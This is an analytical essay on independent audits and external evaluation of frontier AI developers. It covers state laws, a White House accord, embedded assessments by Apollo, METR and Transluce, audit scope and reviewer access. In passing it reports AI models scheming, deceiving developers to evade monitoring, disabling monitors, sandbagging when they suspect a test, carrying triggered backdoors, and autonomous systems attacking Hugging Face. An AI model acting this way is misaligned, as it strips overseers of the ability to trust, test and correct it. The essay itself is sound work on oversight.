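The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. Its main requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. From January 2028, each of them must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or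 to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Every year the developer must also hire an independent auditor to check whether it has met these requirements, so the auditor largely checks whether the company has followed its own framework.

The auditor must describe any material deviations by the company, explain the reasons for them and make any recommendations for improvement. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The Act doesn't require the company to carry out the recommendations or to hold back a model until it has fixed the problem. New York City's law on audits of hiring software similarly requires an audit but not a good result.

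A bad audit could still lead to a penalty. A developer that breaks its own framework violates the Act, and the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The audit report would be useful evidence. It would also make it harder for the company to keep claiming that it follows its framework, because the Act bans materially misleading statements about this unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that had received a damning report would struggle to meet that standard.

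These penalties are small relative to the companies' revenue. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a developer just above the $500 million threshold, and far less for the largest developers. A company that expects to earn hundreds of millions of dollars from a launch might prefer the fine to a delay, although a lawsuit would also bring bad publicity. Only the Attorney General can bring these cases, because the Act gives private citizens no right to sue.

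The company can also make its framework less demanding. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. So a developer that fails an audit against a strict rule might face a penalty for the past year, but could relax the rule before the next audit.

From January 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement, which gives details such as the developer's addresses, owners and contacts. A developer that fails to file one faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. The legislature did not attach a similar condition to the audit, though it could have, for example by requiring a developer to fix serious failures before its next release.

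According to the Daily Herald, OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate. The companies' support could mean either that they were confident of passing the audits or that they thought the consequences of failing were tolerable.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect in January 2027 and requires no audit. A large developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it releases a model, it must disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved. The Act does not by itself require the company to respond if one of those evaluators reports something alarming.

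However, New York has the same penalties as Illinois for a developer that breaks its own framework, so a commitment made in advance can become enforceable. If a company promises in its framework to delay release after a particular finding by an outside evaluator, the Attorney General can take it to court for releasing the model anyway. But a precise promise carries more legal risk than a vague one, so the company's lawyers may prefer a phrase like "we will give appropriate weight to external findings", which would be very hard to break.

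New York and Illinois also require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. One kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. But the definition excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it. Without this exclusion, officials would receive a report every time evaluators deliberately provoked such deception. The exclusion also means that an evaluator could find strong evidence of this danger without triggering the developer's duty to report it.

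The New York law was originally meant to be tougher. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that an amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90 per cent, so a first violation can cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million. Earlier versions also envisioned third-party audits, according to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law*. The state might still add detail, because the final law lets a new office in its Department of Financial Services make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

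California took a similar path with SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), which has been in force since January 2026. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* describes earlier proposals that would have required third-party audits and a "kill switch" for some systems. Among other cuts to the bill, lawmakers reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. In California, too, a bad outside review has legal consequences only if it reveals a breach of another duty, such as the company's duty to follow its own framework.

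### The White House Accord

In September 2026, President Trump and executives from the six companies that have pledged to hire auditors signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company should have four layers: internal controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator that independently assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports.

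After a bad audit, the board committee is supposed to ensure that the company fixes the problem. This goes further than the Illinois law, which lets a company publish its auditor's recommendations and then ignore them. But nobody outside the company can enforce this requirement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements. It also reports that Trump called the agreement morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

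Independent directors can question a chief executive, and a determined board can replace one. But directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, who may lose money if a launch is late. A committee might well act on a finding that threatened the company with ruinous lawsuits, but it has less reason to act when most of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

In December the companies agreed on dates. According to Stan, they must hire auditors, form the internal team and announce a roadmap for technical controls by the end of the year. Minimum internal standards for those controls must be in place by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying only that each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by that date. The companies can therefore sign contracts with auditors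 a month before they have to settle the standards. An auditor hired early could help improve those standards, but might also accept terms that don't make clear what counts as failing.

Supporters and critics of the Accord disagree about whether it is a first step or the final arrangement. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalising industry self-regulation. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, welcomed it as a sign that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, whereas Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start". According to its text, it may make sense to turn the commitments into law over time. Until that happens, the Accord could hardly replace the Illinois audit. Illinois will let developers comply through federal rules instead of its own only if those rules require independent audits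 that are at least substantially equivalent.

### Federal power to stop a model

In the summer of 2026, a US export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, showing that the government can switch one off. De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that customers learned without warning that officials could cut off a critical supplier, with no published criteria or defined path to reinstatement.

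De Mooy mainly discusses a June 2026 executive order that set up a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government access to models for up to thirty days before release. She accepts that reviewing models for security risks before release is reasonable in principle, but objects that officials were running the process informally, relying on pressure rather than law, and kept the framework secret. She proposes a maximum length for reviews, after which the company could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power to stop it. Officials would have to choose from a fixed list of outcomes and give written reasons, and developers could appeal to another government authority.

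These proposals would limit the government's authority but also make it easier to defend. A reviewer that can stop a launch for any reason might do so because the company has annoyed someone in power. Companies and the public would then have trouble telling a safety decision from a political one.

Anthropic has recently made two proposals for federal legislation. The first is a draft bill that it circulated confidentially in Congress and Politico published in October 2026. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026), the government could block a model under the bill only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would need no licence. Amodei set out the second in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would make risk assessments and outside testing mandatory, place evaluators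 inside the labs and give the government power to block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The November plan would let the government step in earlier, while a company is still training a model. The October bill also sets a standard of proof that is hard to meet. Evaluators can show that a model can help someone build a weapon, but they can rarely show that anyone is about to use it that way. A court might accept that the danger is severe but find that it isn't imminent, in which case even an alarming evaluation would not be enough to stop the model.

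Safety advocates criticised the bill as weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws, and if these included the Illinois act, it could have blocked the country's only mandatory audit of frontier developers before it began. In response, Anthropic called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. A reasonable argument for involving a court is that a judge could have tested the government's reasons before a shutdown like the one that summer, but that argument doesn't require a standard as high as imminent catastrophe.

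Amodei's November plan drew the opposite complaint. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reported that Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company was seeking rules that would serve its own interests. Large developers can absorb the cost of assessments and embedded evaluators more easily than new ones, but the waiting period would first affect the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with Elon Musk, had supported Amodei's call in September for a slowdown, but that doesn't mean they support this plan.

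### Does a reviewer need a veto?

Drukarch and Viktorova write that "binding authority is essential" to independent review, but the committees they go on to describe have less power. Their recommendations influence decisions, budgets and timelines, and their conclusions feed into the company's own approval process. Axon's board had this kind of influence in 2019 without the power to block a product. The stronger claim, that review is worthless unless the reviewer can stop a launch, is harder to defend.

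Reviewers without a veto can affect a company through other people. They can publish a finding that leads customers to delay buying a product. They can give a regulator evidence, as an Illinois auditor might. They can also warn a board committee in writing, after which its members can't plead ignorance, and shareholders may sue directors who consciously ignored the warning. These routes all depend on the finding reaching someone who cares about it and has power over the company. They are also slow, so they may work better for a persistent security weakness than for a dangerous model due for release within days.

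A veto can also backfire if the company controls what the reviewer sees. Suppose an adviser who cannot delay a launch gets wide access and catches 80 per cent of serious problems, and the company acts on 40 per cent of the warnings. The company then acts on 32 of every 100 serious problems. A reviewer with a veto can force the company to act on every warning, but does better only if it catches more than 32 per cent of the problems. If the company, fearing a veto, restricts access so much that the reviewer catches only 20 per cent, the veto has made things worse. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how much companies would restrict access in practice. A law can reduce the problem by guaranteeing access as well as authority. Illinois has guaranteed its auditors all materials reasonably necessary for their work, but has given them no power to stop anything.

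False alarms are another problem. If 20 out of 1,000 models were too dangerous to release, and a reviewer blocked 16 of them but also 10 per cent of the safe ones, it would block 98 safe models. Only about one block in seven would be justified. That might be acceptable if the dangerous models could kill thousands of people and each block lasted two weeks, but it would be much harder to justify if blocks were permanent. This is a reason to prefer a temporary power to halt a release, followed by a quick decision from a regulator or court, over an unlimited veto for a private reviewer.

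The best argument for binding authority is that a company can withdraw from a voluntary review once the findings become expensive. The METR staff embedded at Anthropic, for example, are there at the company's invitation. Most reviews so far may have cost companies little, so we can't infer from even years of cooperation what a company would do if a finding threatened a major product.

Withdrawing from a review can hurt a company if outsiders notice. A company that expels its evaluator a week after receiving a bad report invites people to guess what the report said. But a company can usually withdraw less conspicuously, by letting a contract expire, reorganising the division under review, or choosing a more agreeable evaluator for the next model. METR made withdrawal less risky by letting companies leave its risk-reporting exercise silently. It may have had good reason to, since companies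 might otherwise have refused to join.

Legislators could make a reviewer's withdrawal more visible even if they were unwilling to give reviewers a veto. American public companies already have to tell investors promptly when their financial auditor resigns or is dismissed, and disclose certain disagreements with the auditor. A similar rule would let AI developers change evaluators but require them to disclose the change publicly.

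## Who decides what the review covers

Even a reviewer with a veto can't stop a danger that the contract excludes from the review. Clearview AI, which sells face recognition software, once claimed to be "100% accurate across all demographic groups" under a test method from the American Civil Liberties Union. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) points out that this claim did not address the ethical and legal objections to how Clearview obtained its face pictures, which had led to numerous legal actions. Even a skilled and honest tester could not have settled those objections by measuring accuracy.

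### The choices that make up a scope

Suppose a company wants an outside opinion on whether its chatbot is safe for teenagers. It first has to choose what the reviewers will examine, which could be the model alone, the finished app with its age checks and filters, or the way staff handle reports of harm. If they test only the model, it might do well in every test, and the review would miss that the complaints team takes three weeks to answer a worried parent.

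The version reviewed and the date of the review matter because AI products change quickly. Manheim and colleagues note that in less than a year ChatGPT moved to a stronger underlying model, then gained the ability to interpret and create images. Readers may learn little about the December version from a favourable report on the September one. The date also affects what the company can still fix easily. If reviewers find a problem during training, the company can change its training methods, but a week before launch it may only have time to add a filter.

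Reviewers can also miss a serious harm because nobody asked them to measure it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested face recognition software, but for years it did not compare error rates between demographic groups. It became clear only after an outside audit, *Gender Shades*, that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. Raji and colleagues warn that a company's own auditors can come to focus on harms that are easy to measure. Critics accused Twitter, Facebook and the hiring-software company HireVue of concentrating on fairness statistics while neglecting privacy, misinformation or whether the product worked at all.

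Someone also has to set the standard for passing. A chatbot that gives harmful advice in 2 per cent of test conversations passes if the limit is 5 per cent and fails if it is 1 per cent. A company that has already run the tests privately can choose a limit it knows the chatbot will meet.

The choice of method can matter just as much. OpenAI wrote in May 2026 that a modern model's performance depends on its tools and the setup around it as well as on the model itself. A chatbot that answers single questions safely may behave worse after two hours of conversation with a lonely teenager. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* recommends that assessors disclose which system they tested, what tools it could use, how they drew out its abilities, and what resources they had. Disclosure lets other experts see where a method is weak, even though it doesn't improve the method.

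Finally, reviewers often don't learn what they should have asked until they start. A reviewer checking whether a chatbot gives advice on self-harm might notice that it encourages teenagers to keep secrets from their parents. If the contract lets the reviewer follow this up without the company's permission, the reviewer can find problems that nobody anticipated. Otherwise, the company can refuse once it sees what the reviewer might find.

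Limiting a review's scope is often sensible, because reviewers have limited time and money, and an instruction to check whether a company is "responsible" would be hard to carry out. Raji and colleagues surveyed audit systems in fields from finance to nursing homes and found that nearly all had specific standards and rules that helped define the scope. They treat audits of companies' environmental and social responsibility as a warning, because vague criteria have let these audits approve practices without improving them. Still, the company should not be the only one to choose the scope, and readers need to know how narrow it is.

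### Two audits of hiring software

HireVue sells software that scores recorded job interviews. In January 2021 it announced the results of an audit by O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a firm founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. ORCAA's report, *Description of Algorithmic Audit: Pre-built Assessments*, covered only the use of HireVue's ready-made assessments for early-career candidates. ORCAA asked people with a stake in the product about their concerns and considered how HireVue dealt with those concerns. HireVue's announcement quoted the conclusion that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

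Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, read the report and argued in *Independent auditors are struggling to hold AI companies accountable* (2021) that it could not support a conclusion about all of HireVue's assessments, because ORCAA had not examined the most criticised ones, including those that analysed candidates' faces. HireVue said in the same announcement that it had dropped facial analysis, so a casual reader could easily assume that the auditors had examined it.

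The report's title names its subject, and HireVue made the report available, but far more people read a press release than an audit report. The dispute shows how a company can get broad credit from a narrow audit without the auditor writing anything false. Raji and colleagues cite it as an example of what can happen when a company controls how the public learns about a hired consultant's work.

Pymetrics, another hiring-software company, agreed to a more thorough audit. Its applicants play simple computer games, and a model compares their play with that of employees the client considers successful. Before giving a model to a client, pymetrics checks it against the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from American employment law. The check divides each group's selection rate by that of the group selected most often, and a ratio below 0.8 is a warning of discrimination. For example, a model that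 recommends 50 per cent of men must recommend at least 40 per cent of women to pass.

*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes how researchers from Northeastern University audited the way Pymetrics checks its applicant-screening models for fairness. Pymetrics gave them its source code and data. The researchers and the company agreed on which questions the audit would cover, such as whether the code carried out the fairness check, whether the models used applicants' race or sex directly, and whether an employee or client could get around the check by accident or on purpose. Pymetrics could fix problems before publication, but the researchers were free to publish a bad result. They found that the company had implemented the check as promised.

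The reviewers' findings were strong evidence on the questions they asked, because they could read the code instead of relying on the company's description of it. But they did not examine whether the games identified people who would be good at the job. With enough applicants, a program that picked them by lottery would also satisfy the four-fifths rule. An applicant whom pymetrics rejected might care less about that ratio than about whether a balloon-popping game measures anything relevant to working in a bank.

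Unlike HireVue's announcement, the pymetrics paper stated the audit's questions clearly, so readers could see what it left out. But four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, and the company had helped choose the questions.

### When employers decide whether the law applies

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires a similar audit. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell applicants about the tool. The audit compares selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity. It does not have to cover disability or age, or check whether the tool predicts job performance.

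The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it override conclusions from other evidence. In practice, employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this definition. A company whose recruiters look at a score alongside each CV can decide that it is exempt, and doesn't have to tell anyone why.

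For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18, or about 5 per cent, and notices to applicants from 13. The other 373 employers might have used no automated hiring tool, decided that theirs was exempt, or broken the law. An outsider cannot tell which, a situation that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". The students may also have missed some reports, since many were hard to find, but reports that hard to find are of little use to applicants.

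Nearly all the published audits showed ratios above 0.8. These audits are probably not a fair sample, because employers with worse results had a reason to decide that the law did not apply to them, so the ratios may not show that most hiring tools treat groups fairly.

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved in these audits. They concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition so much that most companies considered their tools exempt. Auditors also struggled to get data from employers and software vendors. Sixteen interviews can't show how common each problem was, but they help explain why Wright and colleagues found so few reports.

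In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied largely on complaints but received only two in the law's first two years. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline, operators misdirected three quarters of them. Weak enforcement was therefore part of the problem, and a clearer definition alone would not have solved it.

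The Illinois law on frontier models avoids part of this problem, because its thresholds for revenue and computing power are much easier to verify than how heavily a recruiter relies on a score. But a developer still has much control over what the audit covers, because it writes the framework that its auditor checks.

### How OpenAI sets the scope of outside testing

No law specifies which questions outside evaluators should ask about a frontier developer's new model. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group, says that developers may engage assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". A developer knows its model best, so letting it choose the timing and depth can save time. But it may not want the tests to reveal a problem that would delay its launch.

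OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of outside work, which differ in how much freedom the reviewers have. One kind is independent evaluation, in which outside laboratories apply their own methods to a particular risk. The GPT-5 evaluations included tests of hacking, planning laboratory work, and scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. Another kind is expert probing, in which specialists try a model on realistic tasks from their own field. Biologists, for example, wrote their own scenarios and scored how much the model would help a novice.

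The third kind is a review of OpenAI's methods. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI tried training it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. It asked outsiders to review this experiment instead of repeating it, because few organisations outside the major AI companies have the equipment and expertise to run one. The reviewers' advice changed the final experiment, so the review was substantive by the counterfactual test. OpenAI also published which recommendations it had adopted and why it rejected others. But the review depended on experiments that OpenAI ran, and reviewers in that position may find it easier to spot errors in a test than to notice that a different test is missing.

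In September 2026 OpenAI said it wanted external review to cover more. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants assessors to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that it is adequately managing the risks of an activity. Assessors would check whether the evidence holds up, whether staff followed the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewards deception. OpenAI also wants outsiders to test its safeguards against jailbreaks. An assessor with this remit could find that OpenAI had broken its own rules, which ordinary tests of a model cannot show.

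The agreements OpenAI announced in November are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR; Apollo Research, which studies scheming; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. The table gives each assessment's subject and main limits.

| Assessor | Subject | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four claims, which a team of six will assess in four months |
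| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting rewards by cheating) | Selected tests and a handful of models for six weeks |

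Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the work as having "scoped rules of access". Apollo's four claims are that training did not give models a reason to subvert human control, that strong tests do not draw out such behavior, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. These claims are specific enough to be proved wrong. For example, one clear case of a model trying to disable a monitor during internal use at OpenAI would disprove the third.

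METR has the most freedom, at least on paper. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's terms, which let METR set its own priorities within the chosen training run and change its searches and experiments as it learns more. METR can follow a surprising result without OpenAI's approval for each new question, provided it stays within the agreed access and resources. But it could miss the worst problems if they arose in another run.

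Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains unusually clearly who can widen the review. Transluce can request more access during the six-week review, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It will also publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. OpenAI therefore controls the scope but can't keep its refusals secret, though it can ask for redactions elsewhere in the report.

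Goodfire's work is harder to count as external review. It is mainly meant to help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug their training runs, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work. It could make models safer, and Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but work done mainly for a company's engineers gives the public less reason to trust the company than external review would.

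Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors have "very narrow scopes to their access". OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Both points seem fair. Six weeks may be enough to answer a small question well, and Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027. But OpenAI could describe the four projects as an outside review of its safety, even though they mostly concern whether models disobey their developers and whether anyone would notice. They are not designed to find out, for example, whether ChatGPT harms distressed users, and OpenAI consults a separate expert council on well-being.

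### One model or the whole company

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and the model could do serious damage in that time.

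Apollo also argues that many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. Two companies could have identical models, but one might monitor every copy running on its computers while the other monitors only half, and testing the models would not reveal this difference. Models can also sometimes tell when they are being tested, so good behavior during a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere.

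For its risk report of early 2026, METR asked participating companies for their most capable internal models at the time, along with non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to take place periodically, whether or not a company was about to release something. This makes it harder for a company to keep its strongest model out of the review by delaying the release, though METR still relied on companies to take part and to identify that model.

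The main drawback of periodic review is that new models can come into use between reviews. If a model is equally likely to come into use at any time, a review every six months will reach it after three months on average, and a yearly review after six. Reviewers who cover a whole company also have less time for each model. It would therefore make sense to combine regular reviews of the company with extra tests whenever it trains a much stronger model or gives an existing model new powers. Someone other than the company would need to define "much stronger", or the company could avoid the extra tests the way New York employers avoid bias audits.

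Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims. This gives a wide review some structure and makes it harder for the developer to dismiss a bad result as irrelevant. However, the developer writes the claims, so the review can miss anything they leave out, such as how well the developer protects its model weights from its own employees. Under OpenAI's definition, a safety claim should name the risks and conditions it covers. Evaluators could compare this list with their own and report what is missing, which would partly address the problem.

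### Outsiders who need no invitation

People who investigate without the company's permission can ask whatever they like. Raji and colleagues credit journalists, academics, law firms and campaign groups with some of the most important discoveries about harmful algorithms. These investigations have led to lawsuits, congressional hearings, and companies withdrawing or redesigning their products. But many policy proposals rely on audits that the company commissions, pays for and controls. Internal auditors tend to look for problems that worry regulators and customers. A company that sells software to the police, for example, will focus more on what officers want than on the people they stop and search.

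Uninvited investigators are limited mainly by what they can access. Anyone can test a public chatbot, and a skilled outsider might find a jailbreak that the official evaluators missed. But no outsider can test an unreleased model or find out whether a company ignored a warning from its own monitors, unless an employee leaks the information. Investigators also take a legal risk if they break the product's terms of use. Raji and colleagues therefore list access and legal immunity among the privileges that an audit system might grant, and criticise laws that reserve access for a narrow group, such as the European Union's Digital Services Act, which gives it only to academic researchers.

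Wider access would also have drawbacks. Companies would have to answer more requests, and more people would handle information that could help criminals or competitors. Investigators might also duplicate each other's work on well-known chatbots while nobody studied less prominent systems, such as tools used to decide who gets a flat. A regulator could help by choosing some of the targets. In the audit systems that Raji and colleagues surveyed, public inspections were more likely to begin with a complaint or a sign of risk than to cover everyone. New York's experience shows that relying on complaints works only if people know they can complain and someone responds.

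### Boards that write the audit standards

The other remedy is to let companies hire reviewers but have someone else decide what the review must cover. Manheim and colleagues propose an independent AI Audit Standards Board, similar to the bodies that set accounting standards. A company and its accountant can't agree to leave debts out of the accounts, because the company doesn't decide what accounts must contain. Similarly, a board could require every frontier audit to cover internal use of models, and a company could not negotiate an exemption.

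Manheim and colleagues argue for a standing board because fixed standards go out of date too quickly. Early language models that only produced text seemed unable to carry out long projects. Then in 2023 a program called AutoGPT linked several instances of a model so that they could pursue plans with many steps. An audit based on how people had previously used the model would not have tested for this, but a board could add new tests as such uses appeared. They also argue that the current spread of inconsistent standards does harm, since it fragments the work and companies often ignore the results.

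The board would also have auditors examine how companies build their models. Someone who tampers with training data can leave a flaw that no one can detect in the finished model, so auditors need to see where the data came from. Manheim and colleagues compare auditing AI with inspecting medicines and nuclear power, where inspectors can't judge safety from the final product alone. They want audits to start with the company's structure and commitments and continue after the model is released.

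This would be expensive, especially for smaller developers. The board would also need members who understand frontier models, many of whom work for the companies or hope to. Manheim and colleagues acknowledge that industry has captured standards and regulators in other fields, including pharmaceuticals. A captured board might be worse than letting each company set the scope of its own audit, because every audit would then have the same officially approved gap. Even a good board would need a law, or pressure from insurers and large customers, to make companies follow its standards.

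The two remedies can support each other. Outsiders can show that the standard audit misses something, as *Gender Shades* did with face recognition tests, and a board can then require every auditor to look for it.

### Following the constitution or questioning it

Scope matters especially when reviewing a model constitution, because reviewers can check either whether the model follows the document or whether the document is right.

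Suppose a constitution requires a model to explain the arguments about euthanasia without giving an opinion. Evaluators could write 500 prompts about euthanasia and have people check the model's answers against the rule. If 490 answers comply, the compliance rate is 98 per cent. If the company then changed the rule and trained the model to argue against euthanasia whenever the subject came up, evaluators could repeat the exercise and find 98 per cent compliance again. Both results would be correct, but the public couldn't learn from either of them which rule the model ought to have.

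To judge the rule itself, reviewers would have to consider how it affects patients, families and doctors, what people with different moral views could accept, and whether a company should influence millions of people on such a subject at all. Measurement can help with part of this, such as showing whether conversations with the model change people's minds, but reasonable people would still disagree after seeing all the data.

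Compliance reviews are still valuable because a good constitution doesn't protect anyone if the model ignores it, and users can't check whether the model follows it. Evaluators may also discover that a rule is too vague to test, or that two rules conflict. But a compliance review can record harmful behavior as a success. If a constitution tells the model to respect users' choices, and the model helps someone with anorexia plan a stricter diet, an evaluator allowed to check only compliance might have to mark the answer as correct. The contract should at least let evaluators report such cases.

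The company usually chooses the kind of review, and it has reasons to prefer a compliance review. Compliance reviews produce a clear score, and the company can usually fix a failure with more training. Reviewers of content might conclude that the company should give up a profitable feature or that it had no right to settle a question alone. The Illinois audit of safety frameworks is also a compliance review.

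A company could let an outside body decide when to review the content of its constitution and which parts to examine, while still keeping control of the final wording. The body could then put the euthanasia rule on the agenda even if the company would rather discuss something else that year. Participants in OpenAI's consultation on its Model Spec could not set the agenda in this way.

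## What reviewers are allowed to see

Suppose a developer promises to monitor everything its AI agents do inside the company, and asks an evaluator to check. The evaluator needs the monitoring logs, and probably a conversation with the engineer who knows how many of the alerts people read. An evaluator who could only talk to the model couldn't verify the promise, even with a wide scope and the power to stop a launch.

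### What each kind of access can reveal

Reviewers with the least access send prompts to the finished product and read its answers, as any customer can. This shows them how the product responds to ordinary users, and they sometimes find a jailbreak. But if a chatbot refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, they may not be able to tell whether it lacks the information or was trained to withhold it. If it has the information, one good jailbreak could extract it.

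When a model doesn't explain a procedure, reviewers need to find out whether it lacks the knowledge or its safeguards blocked the answer. Developers can help by giving reviewers access to a "helpful-only" version, which they have not trained to refuse, and by letting them turn off the classifiers, separate programs that screen prompts and answers. If this version can't explain the procedure either, the model probably lacks the knowledge. Developers can also share checkpoints, copies of the model from different points in training, which can show when a worrying behavior began.

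Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies often show customers only a summary of it. The full text, or raw chain of thought, can reveal whether a model failed a task because it misread a file or because it suspected a test and deliberately did badly. However, a model may not write down everything that influences it. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly because it thought the company's model Claude Opus 4 could in theory do a lot of "instinctual" reasoning towards bad ends without this becoming obvious in the company's tests. METR considered this unlikely, partly because of the model's limited abilities.

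Reviewers can learn more with access to a model's internal workings than from its answers alone. Suppose a model must answer yes or no and gives the dangerous answer a probability of 1 in 10,000. A reviewer who can read the model's probabilities learns this from a single query, while one who sees only the answers might need tens of thousands of queries. Reviewers with permission to fine-tune the model can check whether a little extra training brings out a dangerous skill. They can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, for patterns associated with lying. The results of these methods are still hard to interpret, and a pattern that accompanies lying in one setting may mean something else in another.

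Training data can show what a model had the chance to learn. If the developer says it removed papers on dangerous pathogens, reviewers can search for any it missed. They can also check whether the data contained the test questions, in which case a high score may just reflect memorization.

Reviewers can learn from documents and interviews about events from before they arrived. While reviewing Anthropic's report, METR asked about a "deceptive AI persona" that had appeared in early snapshots of a model, and about what Anthropic had done to mitigate it. METR could hardly have learned this by testing the finished model. It also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. Interviews let reviewers ask follow-up questions, but the staff answering them know that their employer may find out what they said.

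Finally, reviewers need enough time to use their access. If a company shares 2,000 pages four days before the report is due, reviewers probably can't examine them all closely. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, adapt old ones or repeat failed tests. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025.

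### Why more testing doesn't always help

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024, in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, that reviewers can't examine a model rigorously if they see only its inputs and outputs. Reviewers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, so the result depends heavily on which ones they think of. Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, add that such tests have proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks and backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only after a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase no tester would think to type.

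Rare faults are hard to find even when no trigger is involved. Suppose a fault appears in 1 of every 1,000 runs. The chance that 500 independent runs all look clean is 0.999<sup>500</sup>, or about 61 per cent, so reviewers have only about a 39 per cent chance of seeing the fault. With 5,000 runs, that chance rises to about 99 per cent.

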